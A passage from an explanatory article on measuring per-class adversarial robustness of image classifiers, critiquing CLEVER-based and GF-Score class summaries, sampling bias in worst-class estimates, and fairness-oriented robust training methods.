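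A class can also have a high mean distance even when many of its images are easily misclassified. In the example with the two signs, "give way" has the higher mean, 0.060 against 0.045, although half of its images withstand no more than 0.02. The tool does not support images or convolutional networks, so it cannot directly replace verification on traffic signs or scans.

### Estimating the distance from gradients

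CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates the distance to misclassification from the network's gradients, which measure how fast the scores change as the input changes. The earlier sign classifier scored a photograph 4.1 for "stop" and 3.8 for "give way". If this gap of 0.3 can shrink by at most 6 per unit of distance, no perturbation smaller than 0.3 ÷ 6 = 0.05 can close it. The same calculation is done for every other class, and the smallest distance is the image's score. A class's score is the average over its images.

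The maximum rate of change is difficult to find. CLEVER samples gradients at random points around the image and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, to estimate the largest gradient, which the sample may have missed. This is feasible for networks that are too large to verify, but if the estimate is too low, the calculated distance will be too large. A maximum estimated from a sample therefore cannot provide a proof, although Bosman and colleagues describe the method as aiming at formal guarantees.

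In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report CLEVER scores by class for software that detects attacks in network traffic. They used about 1.2 million traffic records in 12 classes, including harmless traffic, several kinds of scan and password guessing. Reconnaissance scans scored below 1.5 and password guessing scored above 8.0, which they read as evidence that scans lie closer to the decision boundary.

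The paper's formula and pseudocode both take 100 samples of one class and average the l2 distances between all pairs of them. This is not CLEVER, because the calculation doesn't use the classifier or its gradients, and every model would get the same scores on the same samples. The result measures how spread out a class is, which doesn't show how close it is to being misclassified, since a widely spread class can overlap with its neighbours and a tightly grouped one can lie far from every boundary. Xu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both found that more spread went with more errors, the opposite of how Raj and colleagues interpret it. A second measure in the paper, "perturbability", uses almost the same formula, so agreement between the two adds no evidence.

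A score needs to involve the classifier, because a score based only on distances within the data would be the same for two models that respond very differently to an attack. In the study, a single-step attack with a perturbation size of 0.01 left a neural network with 95.5% accuracy, but reduced the accuracy of a random forest (a group of decision trees that vote) from 99.98% to 26.8%. The attack examples were made for the neural network, so an attack aimed at the forest might have reduced its accuracy even further.

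Under attack in similar conditions, the F-score fell by up to 78% for reconnaissance scans and by 0.04% for password guessing. This matches the order of the supposed CLEVER scores, but the evidence that the classes differ comes from the attacks. The perturbations changed normalised traffic statistics, such as packet sizes and timing, and some of the resulting combinations may be impossible in real traffic.

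### When a third class lies in the way

A class can look safe from a particular mistake only because another class lies in between. This effect is called class shielding. Suppose a classifier places every sign on a scale and picks the class with the nearest centre. "Stop" has its centre at 0, "give way" at 2 and "no entry" at 6, so the boundaries lie at 1 and 4. A stop sign at 0 is misclassified as "give way" once it shifts past 1, but as "no entry" only once it shifts past 4. In a test that allows shifts of up to ε = 3.5, it is never misclassified as "no entry".

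If the developer removes "give way" from the list, the boundary between the other two classes lies at 3, and the same test now changes the stop sign's label to "no entry". The distance from "stop" to any error has risen from 1 to 3, while its distance to "no entry" has fallen from 4 to 3. The CIFAR-10 experiment that removed all dogs from the training set fits this pattern. Many of the cat pictures whose label had changed to "dog" now changed to another class, although retraining had also altered the network in other ways.

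Distance measures differ in how they treat a shielding class, which here is "give way". One-to-one verification, as Bosman and colleagues define it, measures the distance at which the classifier's final answer becomes "no entry", which is 4. CLEVER compares the scores of two classes at a time, and "no entry" overtakes "stop" at 3, even though the classifier would answer "give way" at that point. The distance of 4 applies while the classifier keeps all three classes, and 3 is closer to what would remain if "give way" were removed or the system rejected that answer.

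The class that acts as a shield can change between networks, since the journal paper found that the same image can end up in different wrong classes in different networks. A tester concerned about one particular mistake can search for it directly, then repeat the search while ignoring the scores of the classes in between. If the distance shrinks, as it does here from 4 to 3, the shielding class accounted for part of the apparent safety.

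## Summarising class scores, and how sampling error distorts the summary

Scoring every class produces a list of 10, 43 or 1,000 numbers, which is hard to compare between classifiers. The GF-Score, which Shah and colleagues published in April 2026, reduces this list to four summaries: the gap between the best and worst class, an index of inequality, the lowest score, and an average with a penalty for the gap. Random error in the class scores distorts these summaries. It tends to make the lowest score too low and the gap too wide, especially when there are many classes with few images in each.

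### From confidence to four summaries

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, proposed the underlying measure for whole classifiers. It starts from the classifier's confidence in each class, a number between 0 and 1 calculated from its raw scores. If p_y is the confidence in the true class of an image x, the image's score is:

g(x) = √(π/2) × max(p_y − highest confidence in any other class, 0)

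A misclassified image scores 0, and a correct answer given with complete confidence scores √(π/2), or about 1.253. A class's GF-Score is the average of g over its images. The method is fast because it uses only the classifier's outputs and doesn't need to run an attack. For one large network, Li and colleagues needed 0.038 seconds per image, compared with about 61 seconds for AutoAttack.

Suppose two sign classifiers, A and B, have these class scores:

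| Classifier | Stop | Give way | No entry | Keep right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

For K classes with scores s_1 to s_K and mean s̄, the four summaries are:

| Summary | Name in the GF-Score | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Robustness Disparity Index | highest − lowest | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Gini coefficient | Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient | Σ_i Σ_j \|s_i − s_j\| ÷ (2K²s̄) | 0.19 | 0.10 |
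| Minimum | Worst-Case Class Robustness | lowest | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Penalised mean | Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score | s̄ − λ × range, with λ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.375 |

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, is the average difference between two classes' scores divided by twice the mean score. In A, the differences between the six pairs of signs add up to 0.60. The formula counts each pair twice, so the coefficient is 1.20 ÷ (2 × 16 × 0.20), or 0.19. Doubling every score would double the range but leave the coefficient unchanged. B has a wider range than A but a lower Gini coefficient, and all four signs score higher in B.

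The penalised mean can fall when a class improves. With λ at 0.5 and ten classes, a gain of 0.10 in only the strongest class raises the mean by 0.01 and the penalty by 0.05, so the penalised mean drops by 0.04. At this λ, a gain in only the strongest class lowers the penalised mean whenever there are more than two classes.

### Seventeen CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet classifiers

Shah and colleagues applied the summaries to 22 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers, and automobile was the strongest in 10. The four lowest-scoring classes in all 17 were cat, dog, deer and bird, which Xu and colleagues also found to be the weakest under attack.

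The table shows six of the 17, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an l2 limit of 0.5.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy | Overall score | Range | Gini | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 78.79% | 0.526 | 0.319 | 0.105 | 0.335 | 0.366 |
| Augustin2020 | 72.91% | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.142 | 0.218 | 0.271 |
| Rebuffi_28_ddpm | 78.80% | 0.352 | 0.359 | 0.191 | 0.144 | 0.173 |
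| Engstrom2019 | 69.24% | 0.126 | 0.234 | 0.327 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Gowal2020 | 74.50% | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| Wu2020 | 73.66% | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.047 | 0.049 |

Ranking by the penalised mean instead of the overall score moves Augustin2020 from 2nd to 5th and Wu2020 from 16th to 14th. Engstrom2019 moves the most, from 13th to last. Shah and colleagues call the changes substantial, but the two rankings of the 17 classifiers have a rank correlation of 0.93.

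On ImageNet, the ranges are between 1.13 and 1.23, close to the maximum of 1.253, and all five penalised means are negative. Two classifiers have a minimum of 0.000, which Shah and colleagues interpret to mean that at least one class has no certified robustness.

### Are more robust classifiers more unequal?

Shah and colleagues conclude that classifiers with higher overall robustness tend to treat classes less equally. The range supports this, as its rank correlation with the overall score is 0.90 among the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers. But the Gini coefficient's correlation with the overall score is −0.81, so classifiers with higher overall scores tend to treat classes more equally in relative terms. For the five ImageNet classifiers, the corresponding correlations are 0.9 and −0.9.

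Both measures are valid. The range is the difference between the best and worst class scores, and the Gini coefficient measures how large the differences between classes are relative to the average. Someone who depends on the weakest class would care more about the minimum, which rises with the overall score (0.93). In Augustin_WRN_ext, the cat class scores 0.335, which is higher than the average class score in nine of the other classifiers.

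The classifiers' confidence may explain part of the link between range and overall score. Gowal2020 withstands AutoAttack on more images than Augustin2020, but its overall score is less than a quarter of Augustin2020's because the score measures confidence and Gowal2020 gives less confident answers. Lower confidence also shrinks the differences between classes. When robust accuracy under AutoAttack replaces the overall score as the measure of robustness, the correlation with the range falls from 0.90 to 0.60, and the correlation with the Gini coefficient weakens from −0.81 to −0.67.

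### Is the score a certified distance?

Shah and colleagues describe an image's score as a certified lower bound on the l2 perturbation needed to change the answer, and a class's score as the average of these bounds. They take the bound from Li and colleagues, whose proof does not establish it for an ordinary network.

Like CLEVER, the proof divides the gap between two classes by the fastest rate at which it can shrink, but Li and colleagues use a known constant for that rate instead of estimating it. If a function has values between 0 and 1, averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 gives a smoother function, which can change by at most √(2/π), or about 0.80, per unit of l2 distance. Closing an average gap of 0.5 would then take a shift of at least 0.5 ÷ 0.80 = 0.63. The factor 1.253 comes from this division, since it equals 1 ÷ √(2/π).

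This constant applies to the smoothed function, but the classifier in use is not smoothed. In addition, the noise in the proof is the random input to an image generator, whereas an attacker changes the finished image. Even if the step were valid, it would only limit how fast the average gap over all images can shrink, so it would give no guarantee for any single image.

A simple classifier shows that the claim can fail. Suppose each picture is one pixel with a value from 0 to 1, and the classifier answers "bright" above 0.5 and "dark" below. Its confidence in "bright" rises from 1% at 0.49 to 99% at 0.51. If every picture has one of these two values, the average score is 1.253 × 0.98 = 1.23. This supposed safe distance is larger than the pixel's entire range, yet a change of just over 0.01 reverses any answer.

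Li and colleagues also compared scores with the distances at which attacks succeeded. The score was below the attack distance for 20 generated images, and the average score was below the average attack distance for all 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the score is below the true distance, because an attack can overestimate that distance. The comparison also left out classifiers with zero robust accuracy, which would have been a harder test because undefended networks are often confident and easy to attack.

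Some evidence suggests that the score can rank groups usefully even though it is not a certificate. Li and colleagues used generated faces to score an online service that guesses gender from photographs. The service scored 0.763 for faces with glasses and 0.969 for faces without. After a short Square Attack, 65.8% of its answers were still correct for faces with glasses and 89.0% for faces without. Shah and colleagues compare only overall scores with attack results, not scores for individual classes.

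It is also unclear which images the class scores come from. Shah and colleagues describe using both the standard test sets and generated images. Their overall scores closely match those that Li and colleagues obtained from 500 real CIFAR-10 test images, and mostly differ from those Li and colleagues obtained from generated images. Rebuffi_extra, for example, scores 0.465 in the GF-Score, 0.465 on real images and 0.507 on generated images. If the class scores come from real images, the part of the proof that relies on a generator does not apply to them.

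### What tuning the temperature does

The conversion from raw scores to confidences first divides every raw score by a setting called the temperature, T. A lower T makes the confidences more extreme, and a higher T evens them out. With softmax, the usual conversion, the earlier stop-sign photograph with raw scores of 4.1, 3.8 and 0.5 gets a robustness score of 0.18 at T = 1, 1.13 at T = 0.1 and 0.014 at T = 10. Changing T doesn't change the classifier's answer, "stop", or which attacks succeed against it, so at most one of these scores could be the photograph's exact safe distance.

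The score is not a valid certificate at every softmax temperature T. As T approaches zero, the score of every correctly classified image approaches 1.253, however close the image lies to the decision boundary. A certificate of 1.253 would guarantee that no attack within that l2 distance could change the classification, but on CIFAR-10, attacks at an l2 distance of 0.5 break many correct answers.

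Li and colleagues chose the temperature so that the order of the scores matched the order of the distances found by an attack. The resulting scores conflict with treating each score as a safe distance for its image. AutoAttack broke Rebuffi_extra on 12.8% of 500 generated images with perturbations of at most 0.5. If the scores were safe distances, those images could score at most 0.5. No image can score above 1.253, so the average could be at most 0.872 × 1.253 + 0.128 × 0.5 = 1.157, but the reported average is 1.216. Ten of the 17 classifiers exceed their limits in this way, assuming that the attack results and average scores refer to the same images.

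To avoid running any attacks, Shah and colleagues chose the temperature at which the overall scores rank classifiers most nearly as clean accuracy does, since RobustBench lists clean accuracy for every classifier. They report that this raised the scores' rank correlation with robust accuracy from 0.662 to 0.871 on CIFAR-10, at T = 2.70. The 0.662 can be reproduced from their results table, but the tuned scores there give a correlation of about 0.52, partly because Rony2019 has the fourth-highest tuned score and the second-lowest robust accuracy.

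On ImageNet, the correlation rose from 0.900 to 1.000 at T = 0.10. Because this calculation used softmax, such a low temperature pushes the overall score towards 1.253 times clean accuracy. The perfect correlation may therefore show only that clean accuracy ranks these five classifiers correctly. Shah and colleagues do not report how well clean accuracy alone ranks them.

Their tables report ranges and minimums at temperature T = 1. Using T = 1 avoids tuning but is no less arbitrary, since a different temperature would change the ranges.

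### How precisely the class scores are known

Even if the score measured the right thing, an average over a limited number of images would differ somewhat from the average over all possible images of the class. Shah and colleagues calculate a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any quantity with a fixed minimum and maximum. With n images in each of K classes, all class scores lie within this margin of their true values at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

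margin = √(π × ln(2K/δ) ÷ (4n))

The range depends on two class scores, so its margin is twice as wide. At 95% confidence, the formula gives:

| Test | Images per class | Classes | Margin for each class | Margin for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 10 | ±0.069 | ±0.137 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 1,000 | ±0.41 | ±0.82 |

Three of the CIFAR-10 ranges, including the smallest at 0.111, are below 0.137, so the bound cannot rule out that those classifiers treat all classes equally. For ImageNet, a figure caption in the paper gives a margin of about 0.35 for the range, but the paper's formula gives 0.82. The ImageNet ranges are wider than 0.82, so the classes do differ, though the size of the gap is very uncertain.

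Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it allows for the most scattered scores possible, with half at zero and half at the maximum. Wu2020's class averages range from 0.047 for dog to 0.158 for its best classes, a gap of 0.111. Individual scores lie between 0 and 1.253, and they cannot be that scattered when their averages are this low. Even with the greatest spread these averages permit, the standard error of the difference is about 0.015, roughly a seventh of the gap. The gap is therefore almost certainly real, although the paper's bound does not establish it.

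Li and colleagues' bound is much looser. It requires at least 32e × ln(2/δ) ÷ ε² images for a margin of ε. For the 500 images they used, it guarantees the average confidence gap, which lies between 0 and 1, only to within 0.80. In practice, their scores varied little once they had 500 images.

The ImageNet minimums of 0.000 are weaker evidence than they look because each is based on only 50 images. If all 50 images of a class chosen in advance score zero, up to about 6% of all images of that class could still score above zero, at 95% confidence. If the class is picked from 1,000 after seeing the scores, the limit is about 18%.

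### Intervals for robust recall

Robust recall counts passes and failures, so a binomial interval suits it better than Hoeffding's inequality. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. With p as the observed share of passes and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its endpoints are:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

*Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a study of autism classification, uses this formula to show that 57 correct answers out of 60 are compatible with a true accuracy from 86.3% to 98.3%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared several kinds of interval and found Wilson's best for accuracy with 25 cases or fewer. It also found that intervals for metrics averaged over classes need more cases to reach their stated reliability.

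| Images in the class | Interval if 70% pass | Interval if 98% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.2% to 80.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| 100 | 60.4% to 78.1% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 67.1% to 72.8% | 96.9% to 98.7% |

The standard error of a class's recall depends on the number of test images in that class, not in the whole test set. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026), which classifies vibrations along optical fibres, used 720 test images, 120 per class. The standard error was 0.65 percentage points for overall accuracy but between 0.87 and 2.53 points for the recall of a class. By the calculation in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), estimating a recall of 90% to within 5 points takes 99 cases of the class, even at a confidence level of 90%, and the smallest classes in GTSRB have only 60 test images.

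These intervals assume that the images are independent. Twenty photographs of the same stop sign from one drive contain less information than photographs of 20 different signs, so the real uncertainty is larger. The intervals also apply only to one trained network under one attack, and don't account for the chance that a stronger attack would lower the score or that retraining would change it.

Comparisons between classes of unequal size need extra care. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) shows that sample size by itself biases several common classification metrics, and that metrics can be undefined in small samples. For example, the precision for a rare sign is undefined if the classifier never predicts that sign.

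### Why the lowest score is usually too low

Suppose ten classes all have a true robust recall of 70%. In a test, random error puts some scores above 70% and others below, and the tester reports the lowest. Each class's score is right on average, but the lowest of the ten is too low on average, because picking the lowest favours classes whose random error was negative. In general, the expected value of the lowest score is at most the lowest true score.

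| Images per class | Standard error | Expected lowest of 10 equal classes | Expected lowest of 1,000 equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | 60% | 48% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 63% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 68% | 65% |

With ImageNet's 50 images per class, a classifier that was equally accurate on all 1,000 classes would still appear to have a class 22 points below average. The published gaps are much larger than that, so sampling error alone cannot explain them, but the exact minimum and which class appears weakest may depend heavily on chance.

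Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, analyse the opposite problem, in which a company tests several options and overestimates the one that came out best. The bias is largest when the true values are nearly equal and disappears when one option is far ahead. By the same reasoning, the minimum class score on CIFAR-10 is only slightly too low when cat scores well below every other class, and the error is larger when cat and dog are almost tied.

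Measures of inequality have a related bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups. The range, the ratio of best to worst, the variance and three other measures all overstated the true differences, and more so as the groups became smaller. For ten classes with the same true score and 50 images each, the expected range is about 20 points rather than zero. With 1,000 images each, it is about 4.5 points. The Gini coefficient uses absolute differences between pairs of classes, which random error also tends to inflate.

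Sampling error can distort comparisons between datasets. Class scores will tend to look more unequal for a classifier with 1,000 classes and 50 images per class than for one with ten classes and 1,000 images per class, even if the true differences between classes are the same size.

### Correcting the summaries

A class may be picked as the weakest partly because of bad luck in the sample. The tester can remove this bias by using one set of images to find the weakest class and another to measure it. If no new images are available, the tester can split the test set in half and use one half for each step. Cross-fitting then swaps the halves, repeats the procedure and averages the results, which wastes less data.

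A score from fresh data is an unbiased estimate for the class the tester chose, but that class may not be the weakest. If the true weakest class has a recall of 65% and the tester picks another at 68%, the new score will centre on 68% and make the worst case look better than it is. Berman and colleagues therefore distinguish between estimating the value of the selected option and that of the truly best one. In their simulations, cross-fitting had the least bias when two options were equal, while the uncorrected score did best when they were far apart.

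Another remedy is to pull each class score towards the average, by more when its standard error is large:

adjusted score = α × class score + (1 − α) × average, where α = V ÷ (V + SE²)

V is the variance of the true scores between classes. Suppose a class scores 48% on 50 images, the average is 70% and the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error is about 7 points, so α, the weight given to the class's own score, is 0.67 and the adjusted score is about 55%. This adjustment usually reduces error over many classes, but it will overstate the score of an exceptionally weak class, which is a serious drawback in a safety test.

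A tester who needs a guarantee for every class can calculate a lower limit for each class's score, using a confidence level high enough for all the limits to hold together. The smallest of these limits is a valid lower limit for the worst class. With 1,000 images in each of ten classes, a class that scores 70% gets a limit of about 66%. With 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, the same score gets a limit of about 43%.

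To estimate the spread between classes, Lum and colleagues subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance. If ten classes with 50 images each have an observed standard deviation of 8 points and standard errors of 6.5, the corrected variance is 64 − 42 = 22, which gives a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Bootstrapping an interval for this figure adds random error a second time, because it draws repeated samples from the test results. In a simulation of 100 groups of 50 with no true differences between them, the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero. After a second correction for the resampling, they contained it 99.7% of the time.

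Testers can also rely less on a single class. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a study of how to find wrong labels in datasets, averages the three worst classes. Its sampling favours classes likely to be among those three, but each check still has a 70% chance of being a simple random draw, because a class that looks safe early on may turn out to be one of the worst. It uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the auditor looks at the results. The same approach could suit robustness tests that take hours per image.

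A guarantee calculated over all inputs together cannot replace these class-level limits. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) test a random sample and derive a limit on how often a confident answer is less robust than a stated distance. The number of images they need doesn't depend on the number of classes, which makes the method practical for large networks. But a guarantee for stop signs still requires a sample of stop signs. If the overall guarantee allows 1% of confident answers to fall short and stop signs make up less than 1% of those answers, every stop sign could fall short without violating it.

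## Should each class be scored, and should all classes score alike?

The argument for scoring every class has four premises: averages hide differences between classes, these differences change decisions, testers can estimate them, and the class is the right unit to measure. Whether all classes should reach the same score is a separate question. Shah and colleagues designed the GF-Score to audit finished classifiers without retraining them, while most earlier work on gaps between classes changed how classifiers were trained.

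### Do averages hide anything that matters?

Class scores are needed because the weakest class does not always follow the average. Among the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers that Shah and colleagues scored, the lowest class score rose almost in step with the overall score, but those classifiers had very different overall scores. When averages are close, the classifier with the higher average can have the weaker worst class. In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 in seven ways and tested each version with AutoAttack. Ordinary adversarial training had the second-highest average robust accuracy (47.0%) but the lowest robust recall in its weakest class (18.8%). Their own method, CODAT, ranked fourth on the average (46.6%) and first on the weakest class (32.3%).

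Class scores can affect a decision because some errors do more harm than others and because, as Benz and colleagues warn, an attacker can concentrate on the most vulnerable class. If every error did the same harm and attackers chose inputs at random, the average would give the expected share of failures, and even a large difference between classes might not change the decision.

Which classifier is better can depend on whether attackers can choose which class to target. In Zhi and colleagues' test, TRADES had a higher average score than CODAT, at 49.5%, so it does better against attacks spread evenly over the classes. But its weakest class scored 24.5%, so it fails 75.5% of the time against attacks aimed only at that class, compared with 67.7% for CODAT. If attackers use a mix of the two approaches, CODAT is the better choice once targeted attacks exceed about 27% of the total. A buyer needs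 the weakest-class scores as well as the averages to make this comparison.

### Can testers estimate the differences?

Class scores can be wrong because of sampling error, but also because they were measured on the wrong images. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's weakest class on its training images was not its weakest on its test images. Two training methods that give more weight to weak classes made the class rankings on training and test images agree even less.

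This is a serious problem for a developer who uses training images to decide which classes need help, but less so for a tester, who can use images the network has never seen. The ranking may still not hold for other datasets, though overall robust accuracy has the same limitation.

When a dataset has many classes, the published class scores are often too coarse to compare. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so one percentage point is one image. Zhi and colleagues report that CODAT raised the weakest class's robust recall on CIFAR-100 from 1% to 2%. This shows that the class is very weak under both methods, but not that CODAT helped.

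### Merging cat and dog

The fourth premise, that the class is the right unit, is the weakest. Suppose a tester attacks 100 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs. The classifier labels 20 of the cats "cat", 50 "dog" and 30 something else. It labels 35 of the dogs "dog", 30 "cat" and 35 something else, so robust recall is 20% for cat and 35% for dog.

The developer now replaces the classifier's "cat" and "dog" labels with "pet", without changing the network itself. Of the 200 attacked pictures, 135 now have the right label, so robust recall for "pet" appears to be 67.5%.

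However, the attack stopped at any wrong answer, and for 80 of those pictures it had only turned a cat into a dog or a dog into a cat. The tester has to attack those 80 again, this time aiming for an answer other than "pet". If every new attack succeeds, robust recall for "pet" is 27.5%, the average of the two old scores; if none does, it is 67.5%. In the earlier experiment that removed dogs from the training set, about 60% of the cat pictures that the attack had turned into "dog" withstood it. At that rate, robust recall for "pet" would be about 51%, but this is only a rough guide because that network had been retrained.

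Merging classes can raise robustness but never lower it, because any perturbation that moves an input out of the merged class was already an error under the old labels. A vendor could therefore improve a sign classifier's weakest score by merging all speed limits into one class, even though the classifier's output would no longer show which limit applies.

Leaving classes out can have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network without bird, cat, deer and dog, and the lowest robust recall rose from 18.8% to 50.7%. They read this as evidence that hard classes cause much of the inequality. But in Xu and colleagues' network, trained on all ten classes, the lowest score among the other six classes was already 48.5%. The networks differ, but the comparison suggests that most of the increase came from no longer counting the four weak classes.

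Merging labels raises the overall average just as it raises class scores, so the merging example is no reason to prefer the average. Since class scores depend on the list of labels, the labels should be chosen to suit the decisions that rely on them. If a car brakes the same way for cats and dogs, confusing the two does no harm and they should share the label "pet", but a veterinary clinic needs separate labels.

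### Groups within a class

Some decisions depend on differences within a class. Suppose a test set has 100 malignant tumours, 95 of a common type with 80% robust recall and five of a rare type with 20%. The malignant class scores 77%, which hides the low recall on the rare type just as an overall average hides a weak class.

Researchers call this problem hidden stratification. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) distinguishes two causes. A subclass may be inherently hard to classify because it resembles another class, or it may be so rare that a model trained for average accuracy performs poorly on it. More training examples may help with a rare subclass, but no classifier can separate a subclass from another class that looks exactly like it.

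These groups may differ more than the classes do, and class scores would not show it. In the earlier experiment, white backgrounds changed cat's robust recall by much less than the gap between the best and worst classes. But that experiment tested only one kind of difference, so other groups of cats could differ more.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) examines three ways to find such groups:

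- Experts can label every subclass in advance, which is laborious and finds only the subclasses they thought of.
- An auditor can look through the classifier's errors for common patterns. This takes less work, but the auditor may miss a rare subclass that matters clinically.
- An algorithm can search for clusters in the network's internal features. It fails when the network does not separate an important subclass from the rest of its class.

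The last limitation is less severe for the largest gaps. *No Subclass Left Behind* argues that if a network makes more errors on one subclass than on another in the same class, its representations of the two must be at least partly separate, and that a larger gap in errors makes them easier to separate. The problem remains current. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes comparison by recorded attributes, such as a patient's age and sex, as standard practice, and tests automatic discovery of groups that nobody has recorded.

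Classes are a sensible place to start because every labelled test set already contains them, but a good score for "malignant" doesn't show that the classifier is robust on every kind of malignant tumour. A tester should split a class when errors on its subgroups would cause different harm or are likely to have different causes, provided each subgroup has enough images.

### Do published scores help attackers?

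Zhi and colleagues warn that skilled attackers can identify vulnerable classes and target them. With a table of class scores, attackers would not have to find these classes themselves. On familiar datasets, they would learn little from the table, since most networks are weak on the same classes. An attacker who can query the classifier can also measure its weaknesses directly.

The scores are also of limited use to an attacker with a fixed aim. Someone who wants cars to run through stop signs gains nothing from learning that "no parking" is easier to attack. The scores would most help an attacker who will accept any error and has no access to a classifier with unusual classes, such as one that screens luggage. In that case, the developer could give buyers and assessors the full table under confidentiality and publish only the lowest score, without naming the class. If the developer withheld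 the scores from everyone, people who depend on a weak class would not know it was weak, and a determined attacker might still find it.

### Equality, a minimum, or more where the harm is greater

Class scores can serve three different goals. Xu and colleagues aim for equality. They call a classifier's robustness equalised if, for every class y,

P(some perturbation of size ε or less causes an error, given true class y) ≈ P(some perturbation of size ε or less causes an error)

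Under a minimum, every class must reach a stated robust recall, but some may exceed it. The third goal is more robustness where errors do more harm, so a class whose errors are ten times as harmful might be allowed a tenth as many. Benz and colleagues draw a related distinction between treating all classes as equally important and protecting one critical class.

These goals can lead to different choices. Suppose a developer can produce three classifiers for road signs, and no available training method gets "no parking" above 45%:

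| Classifier | Stop | Give way | No parking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 35% | 55% |
| B | 60% | 57% | 45% | 54% |
| C | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Only C scores equally on all three signs. Under attack, it misses more stop and give-way signs than B and is no better at recognizing no-parking signs. Because "no parking" is limited to 45%, the scores can be equal only if the other two fall to that level.

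If the minimum is 40%, A fails and both B and C pass. B is then the better choice, because it is at least as good as C in every class. A is the best choice for the third goal. If a missed stop sign does 20 units of harm, a missed give-way sign 5 and a missed no-parking sign 1, the expected harm from one attack on each sign is 8.65 units with A, 10.7 with B and 14.3 with C. A cost matrix extends this calculation to cases where the harm also depends on which wrong answer the classifier gives.

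Philosophers call the move from B to C levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) objects to levelling down in fairness methods for groups of people, on the grounds that a strict egalitarian would have to prefer everyone being equally badly off to some people being better off and nobody worse off. Undefended classifiers are the extreme case, where every class has a robust recall of zero.

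The case for equality is stronger when the comparison is between people. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, study a classifier that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their budget limits the difference between the average predicted probabilities for men and women when the classifier is under attack. Men and women are protected groups, while the output classes are high and low income, so the results are not evidence about whether classes should score alike. Rivas and Frank also distinguish protected groups from output classes.

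Their results illustrate a risk of targeting only one measure of equality. In one model, a moderate budget cut the difference in high-income predictions between men and women by 52%, but lowered balanced accuracy, the average recall of the two income classes, by 4.6 points. Recall of high earners, which had been higher for men, also became higher for women.

Equal class scores are valuable only if they benefit the people who rely on the classifier, because pictures of cats and trucks have no claim to equal treatment themselves. But when classes correspond to different people, as when each class is a disease, patients with a rare cancer can reasonably object to a scanner that protects them less than others. Equalizing the scores by lowering those for other diseases would not help these patients, so a minimum score for every class answers their objection better than equal scores.

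### What it costs to narrow the gap

Training methods that improve the weakest class show how much robustness the other classes lose. Xu and colleagues' Fair Robust Learning (FRL), from 2021, starts with an adversarially trained network and repeatedly measures each class on held-out images. It divides a class's errors into those the network makes without an attack and those that occur only under attack. If a class has too many of the first kind, FRL gives those errors more weight. For the second kind, it can also enlarge the class's training perturbations, up to 16/255. Extra weight alone did not work well. When the researchers applied it to deer errors that occur only under attack, those errors fell, but errors on unaltered deer images rose.

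FRL's target allows each class an error rate at most 5 or 7 percentage points above the average. Because the target is relative to the average, it becomes easier to meet when the strong classes get worse. With the 5-point target, FRL raised the weakest class's robust recall from 17.3% to 30.5%, while average clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.0%. The weakest class's error rate under attack was still 16.8 points above the average.

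Sun and colleagues objected that FRL made strong classes worse while improving weak ones. Their 2022 method, Balance Adversarial Training (BAT), adjusts the perturbation for each image. It trains on the last perturbed version that the network classifies correctly and the first that it gets wrong, so that no class receives examples far beyond its boundary. It also reduces the network's bias towards particular wrong answers.

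Two methods published in January 2025 use newer approaches. CODAT minimises the average of the class losses plus a penalty for their spread:

average class loss + √(η × variance of the class losses)

A loss measures error during training, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The other method, spectral regularisation, takes the confusion matrix under attack, removes the correct answers, and penalises the spectral norm of what remains. This norm measures the matrix's overall size and rises when errors are large and concentrated. In a million random matrices for ten classes, the worst class's error was at most 1.16 times the norm, so reducing the norm also limits the worst error. The method needs only two further passes through the training data.

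The table shows CIFAR-10 results under l∞ attacks at 8/255. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the change in the average of all classes except the weakest. The weakest class may differ before and after.

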